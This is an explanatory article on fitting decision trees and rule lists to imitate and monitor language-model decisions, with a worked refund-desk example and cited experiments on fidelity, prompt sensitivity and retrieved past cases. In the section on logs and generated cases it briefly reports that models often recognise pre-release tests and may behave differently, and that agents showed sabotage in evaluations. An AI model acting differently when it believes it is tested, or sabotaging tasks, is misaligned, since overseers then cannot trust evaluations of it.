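# Simple surrogate models of language model decisions: how to build them, check them and use them for prediction and monitoring

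## What a surrogate of a language model is and what it is used for

A surrogate model imitates the answers of a larger model that nobody can read, and is small and simple enough for a person to read in full. Researchers have built surrogates of neural networks since the 1990s. The larger model is now often a language model whose output amounts to a decision, such as whether to approve a claim, mark a message as harmful, or pass a case to a person. The surrogate is typically a decision tree or a short list of if-then rules. People use it to predict the language model's decisions, monitor the model in use, and check whether a new version decides differently.

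### How a language model comes to make decisions

A language model produces text, and it makes a decision when someone gives it a case and accepts only a few possible answers. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical setup for refund, warranty and claim requests. A standing instruction names the organisation and tells the model to apply the written criteria to the verified facts, then answer APPROVE or DENY with a one-sentence reason. The criteria and a short fact sheet follow, and each call to the model produces one decision.

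The step from facts to answer is learned in training rather than programmed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a network of simple units and use a training procedure to adjust the strengths of the connections between them, called weights, over billions or trillions of examples. Further rounds of training then reward some outputs and penalise others. When a company later adds its refund rules to the prompt, the model processes them in a way that training has already established.

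The hot water case from Yao and colleagues shows how much a model's decisions can vary under the same written rules. A guest who rented an apartment for five nights wants a refund because a shower there gets only about ten minutes of hot water. The rules cover advertised amenities that don't work but exclude minor inconveniences. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese language model, approved the request in three of six tries. When the researchers added three similar past cases, each with the recorded decision DENY, the model approved it in none of six. When they changed those recorded decisions to APPROVE, it approved the request in all six.

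So the company's rules differ from the model's policy, which is the model's overall way of turning inputs into decisions on a given task. The policy depends on the model's weights, the prompt and anything else in its context. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses "policy" in nearly the same sense for language models that grade or screen text.

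### Why the policy cannot be read off the weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but looking at them does little to explain the model's decisions. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain networks from their internal workings. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn." One obstacle is that a single unit often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so there is no "late request" unit to find. Another is scale, because most current methods for tracing a computation explain how the model produced one particular piece of text, and they may catch only one of several pathways.

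Even in a favourable case, a full reading of a network's weights is still far off. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied networks with sparse weights, which should be easier to explain individually. They switched off individual weights, noted which inputs this affected, had a language model write a short description of when each weight matters, and checked the descriptions on fresh text. In the sparse networks, 12 to 31% of the weights had a single short description that passed this check. This is progress, but a description of one weight falls far short of explaining how a model decides on refunds. A refund desk that rents a closed model over the internet also has no access to the weights.

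Asking the model for its reasons takes less work but is not much more reliable. In one condition of the hot water experiment, the model approved the request because, it said, the hot water was an advertised amenity that did not function. It refused the same request in another condition, calling the problem a minor inconvenience. The two conditions differed only in the past cases shown beside the request. Gajcin and colleagues also warn that such explanations can sound persuasive without having any causal connection to the decision.

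The remaining option is to study the model's behaviour by feeding it cases, recording its decisions and summarising the record in a readable form. A surrogate built this way describes what the model decides but not how the network reaches those decisions. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical inputs and outputs can run quite different computations.

### The surrogate, and an example to carry along

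The model under imitation is the target model. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general task as a choice of a surrogate $g$ for a target $h$ from some class $\mathcal{G}$ of readable models:

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g,h) + \lambda R(g)$$

Here $L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the target's answers, whether or not those answers are correct. $R$ measures how complicated $g$ is, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much agreement to give up for simplicity.

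The terminology is inconsistent. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, lists "proxy model" and "shadow model" as other names for a surrogate model, and "model extraction" as a name for training one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses "surrogate" in an unrelated sense, for an open language model that stands in for a closed one and is no easier to interpret than the original.

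In an invented example, a shop uses a language model to approve refund requests or refer them to a person. The shop collects 10,000 requests and runs each one five times, keeping the majority answer, because the same request can get different answers on different runs. This is common among close calls. Of 310 requests that Yao and colleagues wrote, DeepSeek approved 65 in one, two or three of four tries. The shop's model approves 7,000 requests and refers 3,000. A small decision tree fitted to those decisions matches the model on 9,700 of the 10,000 requests. However, the model refers 80 of the 100 requests that contain a legal threat, while the tree approves all 100.

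A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. The end points are its leaves. The shop's tree has four:

```
Was the purchase more than 30 days ago?
|-- yes: REFER
|-- no:  Is the amount 200 dollars or less?
         |-- yes: APPROVE
         |-- no:  Is proof of purchase attached?
                  |-- yes: APPROVE
                  |-- no:  REFER
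```

A rule list holds the same policy as an ordered series of conditions, and the first condition that fits settles the case:

```
IF       the purchase was more than 30 days ago  THEN refer
ELSE IF  the amount is 200 dollars or less       THEN approve
ELSE IF  proof of purchase is attached           THEN approve
ELSE     refer
```

A request for 350 dollars, made twelve days after purchase and with a receipt, matches neither of the first two rules, and the third approves it. The rules apply in order, so the first rule refers a 50-dollar request made after 45 days even though the request also satisfies the second. Any tree can be converted into a rule list by joining the answers on the path to each leaf with "and" to form one rule. The list can be unwieldy when the tree is deep on both sides. This tree has no question about legal threats, so the 100 requests that contain them end up in the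 two approving leaves with other requests.

Fidelity is the share of cases on which surrogate and target model give the same decision. For $n$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[g(x_i) = h(x_i)]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. The shop's tree has a fidelity of 9,700/10,000, or 97%, and a later section takes up what that figure hides. A fidelity always belongs to a stated set of inputs; the same tree on another shop's requests would get another number. A region is a set of inputs that share a stated property, such as the 100 requests with a legal threat.

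Coverage has two meanings. It can be the share of inputs for which the surrogate gives an answer. A tree may leave some inputs to the target model, which is called deferral, and a tree that defers on one request in ten has 90% coverage in this sense. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) describes a tree that learns from a language model's answers and uses a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. Reports that fall under a repeatedly contradicted path go back to the language model. Coverage can also mean how much of the input range somebody has checked. The shop's tree has full coverage in the first sense because it answers every request, but nobody has tested it in some parts of the input range.

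### TREPAN, and why fidelity is not accuracy

Most of this existed by the mid-1990s. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that learns a decision tree by using a trained network as an oracle that labels any input. In ordinary tree learning, each question divides the data, so questions near the bottom of the tree are chosen using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the questions asked so far and having the network label them, until it has at least 1,000 cases (in the published experiments) for choosing each split.

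The algorithm also needs a way to decide which leaf to split next. For a node $n$ it computes

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node, and it expands the node with the highest score. A node that receives half of all inputs and agrees with the network on 95% of them scores 0.025. One that receives 1% of inputs and agrees on only half scores 0.005, so it waits, and since Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 questions it might wait forever. That is a sensible way to raise average fidelity, and it pays little attention to rare cases.

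On four data sets the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7 to 95.9% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik reported accuracy, meaning agreement with the true answer, separately. On heart disease the network was right on 84.5% of patients and the tree on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. Since the network was wrong on 15.5% of patients and the tree disagreed with it on only 5.9%, the tree repeated the network's mistake on at least 9.6%, as a good surrogate should. On a DNA task, by contrast, the tree matched the true answer slightly more often (87.6% of cases) than it matched the network (85.7%).

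Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, makes the same distinction for current methods and recommends testing the two separately. The two can differ widely. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Several had high fidelity but did worse at the task than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Accuracy may also be hard to define for approval decisions, because some requests have no clear correct answer. Three annotators checked 40 of the close-call requests from Yao and colleagues against the written rules, and the rules did not directly settle 35 of them. Fidelity is still well defined in such cases. In the refund example, the tree matches the model 97% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many customers should have received refunds.

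### Global and local surrogates

The shop's tree is a global surrogate because it approximates the model on the whole task. A local surrogate approximates the model only near one input, such as one customer's request and close variants of it (a higher amount, no receipt, an angrier tone).

Both kinds spread in the 2010s. The best-known local method, LIME, dates from 2016. It generates variations on the input, collects the target's answers, and fits a simple model, often a weighted sum of features, in which the variations closest to the input count most. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) argued for global trees instead, because an analyst with local explanations has to check every prediction one at a time. Like TREPAN, their method samples new inputs where the tree needs them. They applied it to a model of diabetes risk, and the tree revealed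 a causal problem in the model, which a physician confirmed.

Global and local surrogates fail in different ways. A global surrogate can miss parts of the task where the target behaves differently, so *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends flagging the regions where the global view is unreliable. A local surrogate should be more accurate near the point it explains, but that depends on how its makers define the neighbourhood. Burger took 50 points where a small neural network was almost undecided between two classes and fitted a local surrogate around each. The squared difference between the two models' probabilities averaged 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.1094 in the innermost zone, around the point the surrogate was meant to explain. Few of the sampled variations fell in that zone, so errors there had little effect on the overall average.

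Local surrogates, which explain single decisions, can be merged into a global one. Gajcin and colleagues did this for language models that screen text for harm. For each decision, such as the verdict that "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" is harmful, they extract the concepts that support the verdict and those that count against it. They then merge these local explanations into one set of rules. On each of seven data sets, the merged rules reproduced between 71% and 98% of the decisions of one screening model, Granite Guardian.

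### What people use surrogates for

The simplest use of a surrogate is to predict the model's decisions. Someone at the shop can see from the tree, without running the model, that the model will probably refer a request made 45 days after purchase to a person. The shop can also run the tree over a year of old requests in seconds to estimate how much staff time the model's referrals would take. Both uses need a global surrogate because the shop has not yet run the model on these requests.

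For monitoring, the shop runs the tree alongside the live model and looks at the requests on which they disagree. A disagreement may be one of the cases the tree always got wrong, or the model's behaviour may have changed. To tell which, the shop has to know beforehand where the tree tends to be wrong, which is why so much of the work on surrogates goes into finding their failures.

The last use is comparing versions of a model. Developers keep adjusting models after release, often by further training, so a company that rents a model may have the same prompt answered by a successor. Barez and colleagues note that an evaluation made before such an update no longer describes the model that is running, and the same is true of a surrogate. The shop can test its old tree against the new model, or fit a second tree and compare the two. If the new model refers everything older than 14 days, the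 first question in the second tree should show 14 where the first tree shows 30. But two trees fitted to the same model can also differ, so a changed number is a reason to compare the models' decisions directly.

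## Choosing the decision, the inputs and the test cases

A surrogate learns from a table in which each row describes one case and records the target model's decision on it. A better fitting method can't repair most mistakes made in building this table. If the table has no column for legal threats, for instance, a decision tree can't split on them.

### Fixing the model, the prompt and the settings

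A policy is specific to one model version, one prompt and one set of settings. The shop should record the exact version, because a product name may point to a newer model next month. It should also record the full prompt, whether the model reasons in writing before it answers, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. These settings can change decisions. DeepSeek approved fewer requests when Yao and colleagues switched on its written reasoning.

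Rewording a prompt can change a model's decisions far more than rerunning it does. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models grade text using a standard prompt and four paraphrases of it. For example, one version used "understandable" where another used "clear and easy to comprehend". When the same prompt was run five times at a temperature near zero, 89.8% of verdicts were identical. Across the five wordings, only 32% were identical on yes-or-no questions. People given the same rewordings were much more consistent. Paraphrases closer in meaning to the standard prompt did not give more consistent verdicts, but the paraphrases were all so similar that this was a weak test. If someone at the shop tidies up the refund prompt, the decisions collected before the edit describe a policy that is no longer in use.

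### Turning answers into decisions

The model's answer also has to be one of a few values. The simplest way to ensure this is to restrict the output format. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three language models diagnose pupils' errors in maths tutoring dialogues, and the output format accepts only six labels. If the model answers in free text, someone has to extract the decision afterwards and check a sample by hand.

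Some answers will fit none of the values. When Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) put survey questions to eleven models in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, some replies listed several options and a few were refusals to make a hiring decision. Dropping such rows is risky because the model may refuse mostly in one region. The shop can count an unusable answer as a referral, since a person would have to handle the request anyway.

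Then there is randomness. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces it but doesn't remove it, because, as *BT-APE* (2026) explains, the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change the output. The usual remedy is a majority vote over several runs, as at the shop. If the model gives its more common answer with probability $p$, the majority of three runs matches that answer with probability

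$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 97%, and five runs raise it to 99%. For $p = 0.6$ it is 65%, and five runs raise it to 68%. Repetition therefore removes most of the noise when the model strongly favors one decision, but little of it when the decision is close.

A few runs also don't reliably show which cases are close. Yao and colleagues collected 34 more decisions on each of the 65 requests where DeepSeek's first four decisions were split, and only 24 of those requests stayed between 25% and 75% approval. The shop should keep the count (say, three approvals out of five) with the majority answer, because it will need the counts later to estimate the noise floor, the rate at which the same version gives different decisions on the same request.

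### Four kinds of input

The target model reads the customer's whole message. The surrogate needs something simpler, and there are four common choices:

| Input | What the surrogate receives for one refund request | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Structured fields | 12 days since purchase; 350 dollars; receipt attached | The shop's order system |
| Text embedding | Several hundred numbers computed from the message | An embedding model |
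| Labelled concepts | Legal threat: yes; angry tone: no | A second language model |
| Self-reported factors | Receipt attached: weight 0.6; recent purchase: weight 0.3 | The target model |

Structured fields give the most readable surrogate, and the shop's tree uses them, but the surrogate can't account for anything the fields leave out. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) wrote 3,000 pairs of short cases in ten areas of work. The cases in each pair had the same relevant facts but differed in a name, a credential or the phrasing. In finance, changing the credential flipped 22.6% of eleven models' decisions. One model recommended buying a share when the analysis came from a top analyst at JP Morgan, and holding it when the same figures came from an investor's blog. A table with columns only for revenue and growth would record these two cases as identical rows with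 different decisions.

Finance was the extreme case. Across all ten domains, credentials flipped an average of 5.8% of decisions, barely more than the roughly 5% that flipped when Basu and Chakraborty changed only punctuation or a single synonym. In customer service, the rate was close to zero. Whether the input fields are enough therefore has to be tested for each task.

An order system can supply fields such as dates and amounts, but if a language model has to extract them from the message, it adds errors of its own. Basu and Chakraborty had each model extract the facts and used fixed rules to make the decision. This made most models more consistent, but GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently.

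With a text embedding, nobody has to choose fields or guess beforehand which parts of the message matter. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A light classifier can learn from these lists. The drawback is readability, since the shop can't interpret a rule like "if number 212 exceeds 0.3, refer".

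Embeddings also represent quantities poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on synthetic financial text and found that they generally preserved numerical details poorly, such as the difference between 2% and 20% growth. This is a problem for a refund policy that depends on 30 days and 200 dollars. The shop could add the fields to the embedding, but this won't help on tasks without useful fields, such as the language-inference task in a later section that embeddings could not support.

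Labelled concepts are a compromise that keeps the tree readable while still drawing on the text. A second language model answers fixed questions about each message, such as whether it threatens legal action, and the surrogate learns from the answers. Finding the right concepts is the hard part. Gajcin and colleagues use a generator to propose candidates, a separate step to find the words that influenced the decision, and a verifier to check that each concept has a causal basis in the input. Every label still requires a model call, and the labels can change with the wording of the labelling prompt, as with any other prompt.

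### Letting the model name its own factors

The target model can also supply the inputs itself. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, use this idea to build a local surrogate around one text, such as a film review that the model has to rate as positive or negative. The model gives a probability and a list of reasons with importance weights. The researchers repeat the question ten times, collect 50 reasons and have the model condense them into five. They then change the five weights slightly at random, show the model the same review with the changed weights, and ask for a new probability. After 50 rounds they fit

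$$\hat{p} = \beta_1 w_1 + \dots + \beta_5 w_5$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on reason $i$ and $\beta_i$ is how strongly the reported probability moves with it.

The size of the random changes matters. Over a wide range the true relationship may curve away from a straight line, while over a narrow one noise swamps the signal. For changes of up to $\delta$ in each of $d$ weights, Chen and colleagues approximate the squared error as

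$$\text{MSE}(\delta) = \frac{\lVert H \rVert_F^2\,\delta^4}{36} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d}$$

where $H$ describes the curvature, $\sigma^2$ the noise and $n$ the number of queries. The first term grows with $\delta$ and the second shrinks. The error is smallest at

$$\delta^* = \left(\frac{9d\sigma^2}{n\lVert H\rVert_F^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)}$$

and the researchers discard any change larger than that.

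So far, only what the model is told about its reasons has changed. To test the surrogate on changes to the text itself, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text to strengthen or weaken particular factors ("thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging"). They then asked the target for a new probability and new weights, and put those weights into the fitted equation. Across four models and three data sets, the average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the target's ranged from 0.004 to 0.076. Always guessing 0.5 gave between 0.116 and 0.365. SHAP, an older method that scores individual words, had a slightly smaller error than the surrogate in two of the twelve combinations of model and data set.

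Agreement is weaker elsewhere. On the altered weights, $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that a fitted equation accounts for, was only 0.16 to 0.42. It was lowest where the model was nearly certain. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, it was 0.39 in the confident cases and 0.59 in the others. Chen and colleagues argue that a confident model's outputs barely change with new weights, which leaves little variation to explain. The smaller coefficients in most of the confident cases are consistent with this. On the rewritten texts, the surrogate's probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.85 or more in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku on prompts that look harmful but may not be, where the correlation was 0.70.

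In a medical test, three gastroenterologists judged whether each factor pushed the diagnosis in the direction they expected. Their agreement with the surrogates ranged from 0.46 to 0.70 depending on the model, and their agreement with one another was 0.635. These figures measure whether the factors look sensible to doctors, not the surrogates' fidelity.

LAMP has a more basic drawback for the shop: to use its equation on a new request, someone must first ask the target model for its weights, when they could just ask for its decision. LAMP therefore can't replace the model on a year of old requests, but it is useful for checking whether a model's stated reasons and its answers change together.

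### Logs, vignettes and generated cases

Production logs are the obvious source of cases because they contain what customers actually write. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes three faults in the tests that developers usually run before a release: they cover too few uses, they over-represent difficult prompts, and models often recognise them as tests and may behave differently. The OpenAI researchers instead took real conversations up to a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and used these replies to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Where the rate changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

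However, logs contain few rare cases because they record requests in proportion to how often they occur. If a kind of request makes up a share $r$ of traffic, a random sample of $n$ requests contains at least one with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. This probability reaches 95% when $r$ is about $3/n$. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, put this share at roughly 0.003% for 100,000 conversations. For the shop's 10,000 requests it is 0.03%, and a single example is far too little to fit a rule to. Williams and colleagues still recommend stress tests for such cases.

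Logs also go out of date. Sheahan and Carroll replayed public chats from 2023 and 2024 to predict recent failure rates. The predictions were fairly accurate for ordinary conversation, but the prediction errors were about 37 times larger for failures tied to agentic work, in which the model uses tools over many steps.

Another problem is that attributes in a log tend to occur together. If customers who write after 30 days have usually lost the receipt, the log has hardly any late requests with a receipt. A tree may then split on the receipt even though the model's decision depends on the date, and still score well on the log.

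Designed vignettes solve this problem. A vignette is a short invented case, and in a factorial design the researcher combines the attribute values so that each attribute varies independently. Social scientists have used the method on people since the 1970s. The shop could combine five purchase dates, four amounts, receipt or no receipt, and legal threat or no legal threat. That makes 5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 80 vignettes. Half of them contain a legal threat, compared with one in a hundred requests in the log.

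Stating an attribute explicitly can change a model's answer. Weeber and colleagues used four such surveys with 192 to 1,296 vignettes each, collected 200 answers per vignette from each model, and estimated the effect of each attribute by linear regression. In one survey, respondents acted as landlords choosing whom to invite to a viewing. People in Germany rated trans applicants lower than other applicants. Most models trained to follow instructions did not, and several rated them higher. Yet the same models showed stereotypes in less explicit tests. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger behaviour learned in training, though they didn't test that mechanism directly. The refund model might likewise react differently to a vignette that states "the customer threatens legal action" than to a letter that mentions a lawyer in its last line.

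The shop could also have a language model write the cases. This takes little effort and gives more natural wording, but the cases can be too similar. In *From What to How* (2026), a model that wrote software tests produced near-duplicates and consistently overlooked pending bookings, though it covered confirmed and cancelled ones. Generated cases can also provoke behaviour that seldom occurs in use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites work by Lindner and colleagues on Gemini agents, in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to near zero. One remedy is to score each generated step for realism and have it revised if the score is too low.

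Filtering by the target model's own decisions is riskier. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues had DeepSeek draft past cases and kept only those that DeepSeek decided the intended way twice. That suited their purpose, but using this filter to build a surrogate would remove the surprising decisions. The shop probably needs all three sources, with each case's source recorded in its row, because fidelity measured on vignettes doesn't carry over to traffic.

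### The weights of a hiring model

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a plain summary can recover from vignettes. The researchers worked at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They combined realistic attribute values into 10,800 profiles of software developers and paired each with 16 project descriptions, for a total of 172,800 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model in use on the marketplace, scored the chance of hiring from 0 to 10. The researchers ran every pair three times at temperature 0 and averaged the three scores. Scores differed between runs for only 2.48% of pairs.

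They then fitted a linear regression, which starts from the score of a reference candidate and adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each difference from that candidate. The reference candidate was a man with a European name, a master's degree, a strong reputation on the platform, and skills, experience and a price that matched the project's requirements.

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
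|---|---|
| Less experience than required | −2.25 |
| No past projects, ratings or badge | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Daily rate above or below the target | −0.3 to −0.6 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | Under +0.01, not statistically significant |

The regression had an $R^2$ of 0.90. A random forest, which averages many decision trees and can capture combinations of attributes, reached 0.93 on the same data. In this setting, the model behaves almost as if it were adding up points, and a person can read the whole list of points in a minute. Surprisingly, the model penalized asking for too little money. Its explanations suggest that it treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience.

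An $R^2$ of 0.90 is less reassuring when the predicted scores are used to make decisions. The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so the unexplained tenth of the variance leaves a typical error of $1.3 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or about 0.4 points. If a client interviews everyone above 6.5, the centre of the scores, many candidates will be within 0.4 points of the cutoff, and the regression will put some of them on the wrong side.

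The averages also hide differences between groups. An Arabic-sounding name had almost no effect overall, but when the researchers let the weights vary by group, they found several effects that partly cancelled out. With everything else matching the project, these candidates scored 0.026 points lower. They lost a further 0.068 points for having no reputation on the platform, but their penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller. For women, the model was stricter about industry background and low rates, and more lenient about inexperience. These effects are tiny compared with a penalty of 2.25, but they matter to someone checking for discrimination, and they don't appear in the main table.

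The weights also change with the form of the question and with the job. When Hoffmann and colleagues had the model rank three candidates instead of scoring them one at a time, skills became by far the most important attribute, and names and education gained weight. A surrogate fitted to scores is therefore a poor guide to a system that ranks candidates. For a different job, writing web content, the model marked women down on average.

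### When the surrogate lacks an input

All of this assumes the table includes everything that affects the decision. Many companies show the model similar past cases along with each request, and a surrogate fitted to the request alone can't account for their effect. In the hot water case from the first section, DeepSeek approved the request every time or never, depending only on whether the same three past cases were labelled APPROVE or DENY.

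Let $m$ be the model's average approval rate for one request over all the sets of past cases that might appear beside it. A surrogate that ignores those cases has to give the same answer every time, so its fidelity on that request can't exceed

$$\max(m,\; 1-m)$$

If the two sets of labels are equally common, $m$ is 0.5 for the hot water request. The best possible surrogate is then right half the time on that request, and neither more data nor a deeper tree will help. Repeated runs with the same past cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would look perfectly consistent.

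The hot water request is an extreme example of a general effect. Across 65 close calls under nine public refund, warranty and claims policies, changing the labels on the past cases from DENY to APPROVE raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that it should decide by the written criteria reduced the effect to 21.8 points. Yao and colleagues also used a keyword search to choose the past cases from a stored collection, as a real system would. Reversing every stored label then moved the approval rate 24.9 points towards the reversed labels. The shift would presumably be smaller across all of a shop's requests, because they had selected requests that DeepSeek found hard to decide.

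Adding a column for the number of past approvals would help, but it would not be enough, because the model is also less likely to approve a request when the facts of the past cases favor approval. With three APPROVE labels, DeepSeek approved 76.7% of requests when those facts favored denial and only 40.0% when they favored approval, possibly because a request looks better beside weak cases than beside strong ones. The shop should therefore save everything the model received with each request, including the retrieved cases, and decide afterwards which columns to make from it. To test a suspected input, it can change only that input and see whether decisions change more often than they do between identical runs.

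The choice of columns also depends on the model. The labels shifted Claude Haiku 5.5's decisions by 28.2 points, but Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the larger Claude Opus 5.5. The facts of unlabelled past cases affected both models. If the shop switches from Haiku to Opus, a column of past approvals may stop being useful while the facts of those cases still matter.

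## Fitting a decision tree, a rule list or a small classifier

Fitting a decision tree to the table of cases and decisions takes seconds. The standard algorithm, CART, dates from 1984. It starts with all the cases in one group, tries every yes-or-no question that can be asked about a single column, and splits the group using the question that best separates approvals from referrals. It then repeats this within each new group. The method is greedy: it picks the best question at each step without considering how that choice affects later splits.

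### One split by hand

To compare questions, CART needs a number for how mixed a group is. The usual choice is Gini impurity,

$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group that received decision $k$. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the group received different decisions. It is 0 when the model decides every case the same way and 0.5 when two decisions are equally common. If a question divides $n$ cases into groups of $n_L$ and $n_R$, its gain is

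$$\text{gain} = G - \frac{n_L}{n}G_L - \frac{n_R}{n}G_R$$

The shop's model approves 70% of requests and refers 30%, so the whole table has an impurity of $1 - 0.7^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.42$. Suppose the model refers 1,900 of the 2,000 requests made more than 30 days after purchase and 1,100 of the other 8,000. The two groups have impurities of 0.095 and 0.237, and the gain is

$$0.42 - 0.2 \times 0.095 - 0.8 \times 0.237 = 0.21$$

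Suppose the shop adds a column for legal threats. The model refers 80 of the 100 requests that contain one, but asking about threats first would gain only 0.005, about a fortieth as much, because taking out 100 requests hardly changes the mixture in the other 9,900, however differently the model treats those 100.

CART therefore starts with the date. It then splits the 8,000 more recent requests by amount, and the larger amounts by proof of purchase, which gives the shop's original tree:

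| Leaf | Requests | Model refers | Tree's answer | Fidelity at the leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30 days | 2,000 | 1,900 | Refer | 95% |
| Up to 30 days, 200 dollars or less | 5,000 | 100 | Approve | 98% |
| Up to 30 days, over 200 dollars, proof | 2,000 | 50 | Approve | 97.5% |
| Up to 30 days, over 200 dollars, no proof | 1,000 | 950 | Refer | 95% |

The last column is useful when applying the tree to a new request. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a system for reasoning over decision trees, treats this share as the tree's confidence in its answer. However, the share is an average over the leaf, so a small request with a legal threat gets a confidence of 98% even though the model will probably refer it.

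### When to stop splitting

Without a limit, CART keeps splitting until all the cases in each leaf have the same decision or no question can divide them further. That would fit noise, since some of the shop's majority answers rest on three approvals out of five. The shop can cap the depth, which is the number of questions on the longest path (a depth of three allows at most eight leaves). It can also cap the number of leaves, or require a minimum gain from each split or a minimum number of cases in each leaf. Another algorithm, CTree, splits only when a statistical test finds an association between a column and the decisions. A later section on coverage describes some newer trees with statistical guarantees.

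These limits also determine which regions the tree can represent. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 ways of summarising random forests and generally required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the training cases. Under that rule, a region with fewer than 1,000 requests at the shop could not have its own leaf.

Even a minimum leaf size of 100 cases would be too high for the legal threats, because the tree's earlier questions have already divided them. Say 60 are in the leaf for small amounts, where the model refers 50 of them, and 40 are in the leaf for larger amounts with proof, where it refers 30. Splitting off the legal threats in both leaves would correct a net 60 decisions and raise fidelity from 97% to 97.6%, but neither new leaf would reach 100 cases. A rule list can cover all 100 with one extra rule at the top, "if there is a legal threat,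 refer".

The fitting method may not find that rule. inTrees, one of the methods that Mairhöfer and colleagues tested, collects candidate rules from the trees of a random forest. It picks the rule with the lowest error, sets aside the cases that rule covers, and re-evaluates the remaining rules on the other cases. The threat rule is wrong on 20 of its 100 requests and the rule for late requests on only one in twenty, so this kind of search may pick the threat rule only after other rules, or not at all.

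Greedy fitting also misses questions that help only in combination. Suppose an order system records whether a parcel arrived, the customer says whether it arrived, and the model refers every request where the two conflict. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting on either answer alone gives no gain, so a tree that requires a positive gain will never split.

An exact solver avoids this by searching over whole trees instead of choosing one question at a time. Vidal and Ferry point out that existing solvers for optimal trees and rule lists can fit surrogates if the target model's outputs replace the true labels. These solvers also accept constraints, such as a maximum depth or a requirement that a later request is never more likely to be approved than an earlier one. However, computing time can grow very quickly with the number of columns and the size of the tree.

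Vidal and Schiffer (2020) showed how to build a single decision tree that gives the same answer as a random forest on every input. Their method uses the forest's own splits. A language model has no such splits, so its surrogate has to be fitted to samples of its decisions.

### Asking the target model for more labels

A surrogate's training data can be extended as needed, because the target model will label any case that someone writes. In ordinary machine learning, the data set is fixed. For example, a hospital with records of 400 patients can't find out what would have happened to a hypothetical 401st.

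TREPAN and the 2017 method of Bastani and colleagues both fill leaves that have too few cases by generating new inputs and having the target model label them. The Bastani method first fits a mixture of bell curves to the available inputs. For each leaf, it then draws new inputs that satisfy every condition on the path to that leaf, has the target label them, and uses the labels to find the best question for splitting the leaf. It splits the leaf whose best question gives the highest gain, and repeats until the tree reaches a set size.

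Drawing cases directly from within the leaf matters when few inputs reach it. If 0.6% of inputs do, collecting 1,000 cases by drawing from all inputs and discarding those that miss the leaf takes about 167,000 draws. An older method called born-again trees worked this way. It ran short of new cases deep in the tree, and its trees had lower fidelity at every size in both main tests.

Bastani and colleagues also compared their trees with CART on twelve other combinations of task and target model, and theirs had higher fidelity in all twelve. The margin was often small. On breast cancer data with a random forest as the target, the scores were 0.957 and 0.945, and on prostate cancer data, with only 97 patients, they were 0.900 and 0.818. (These are F1 scores, a measure of agreement that gives more weight to the rarer decision than plain fidelity does.)

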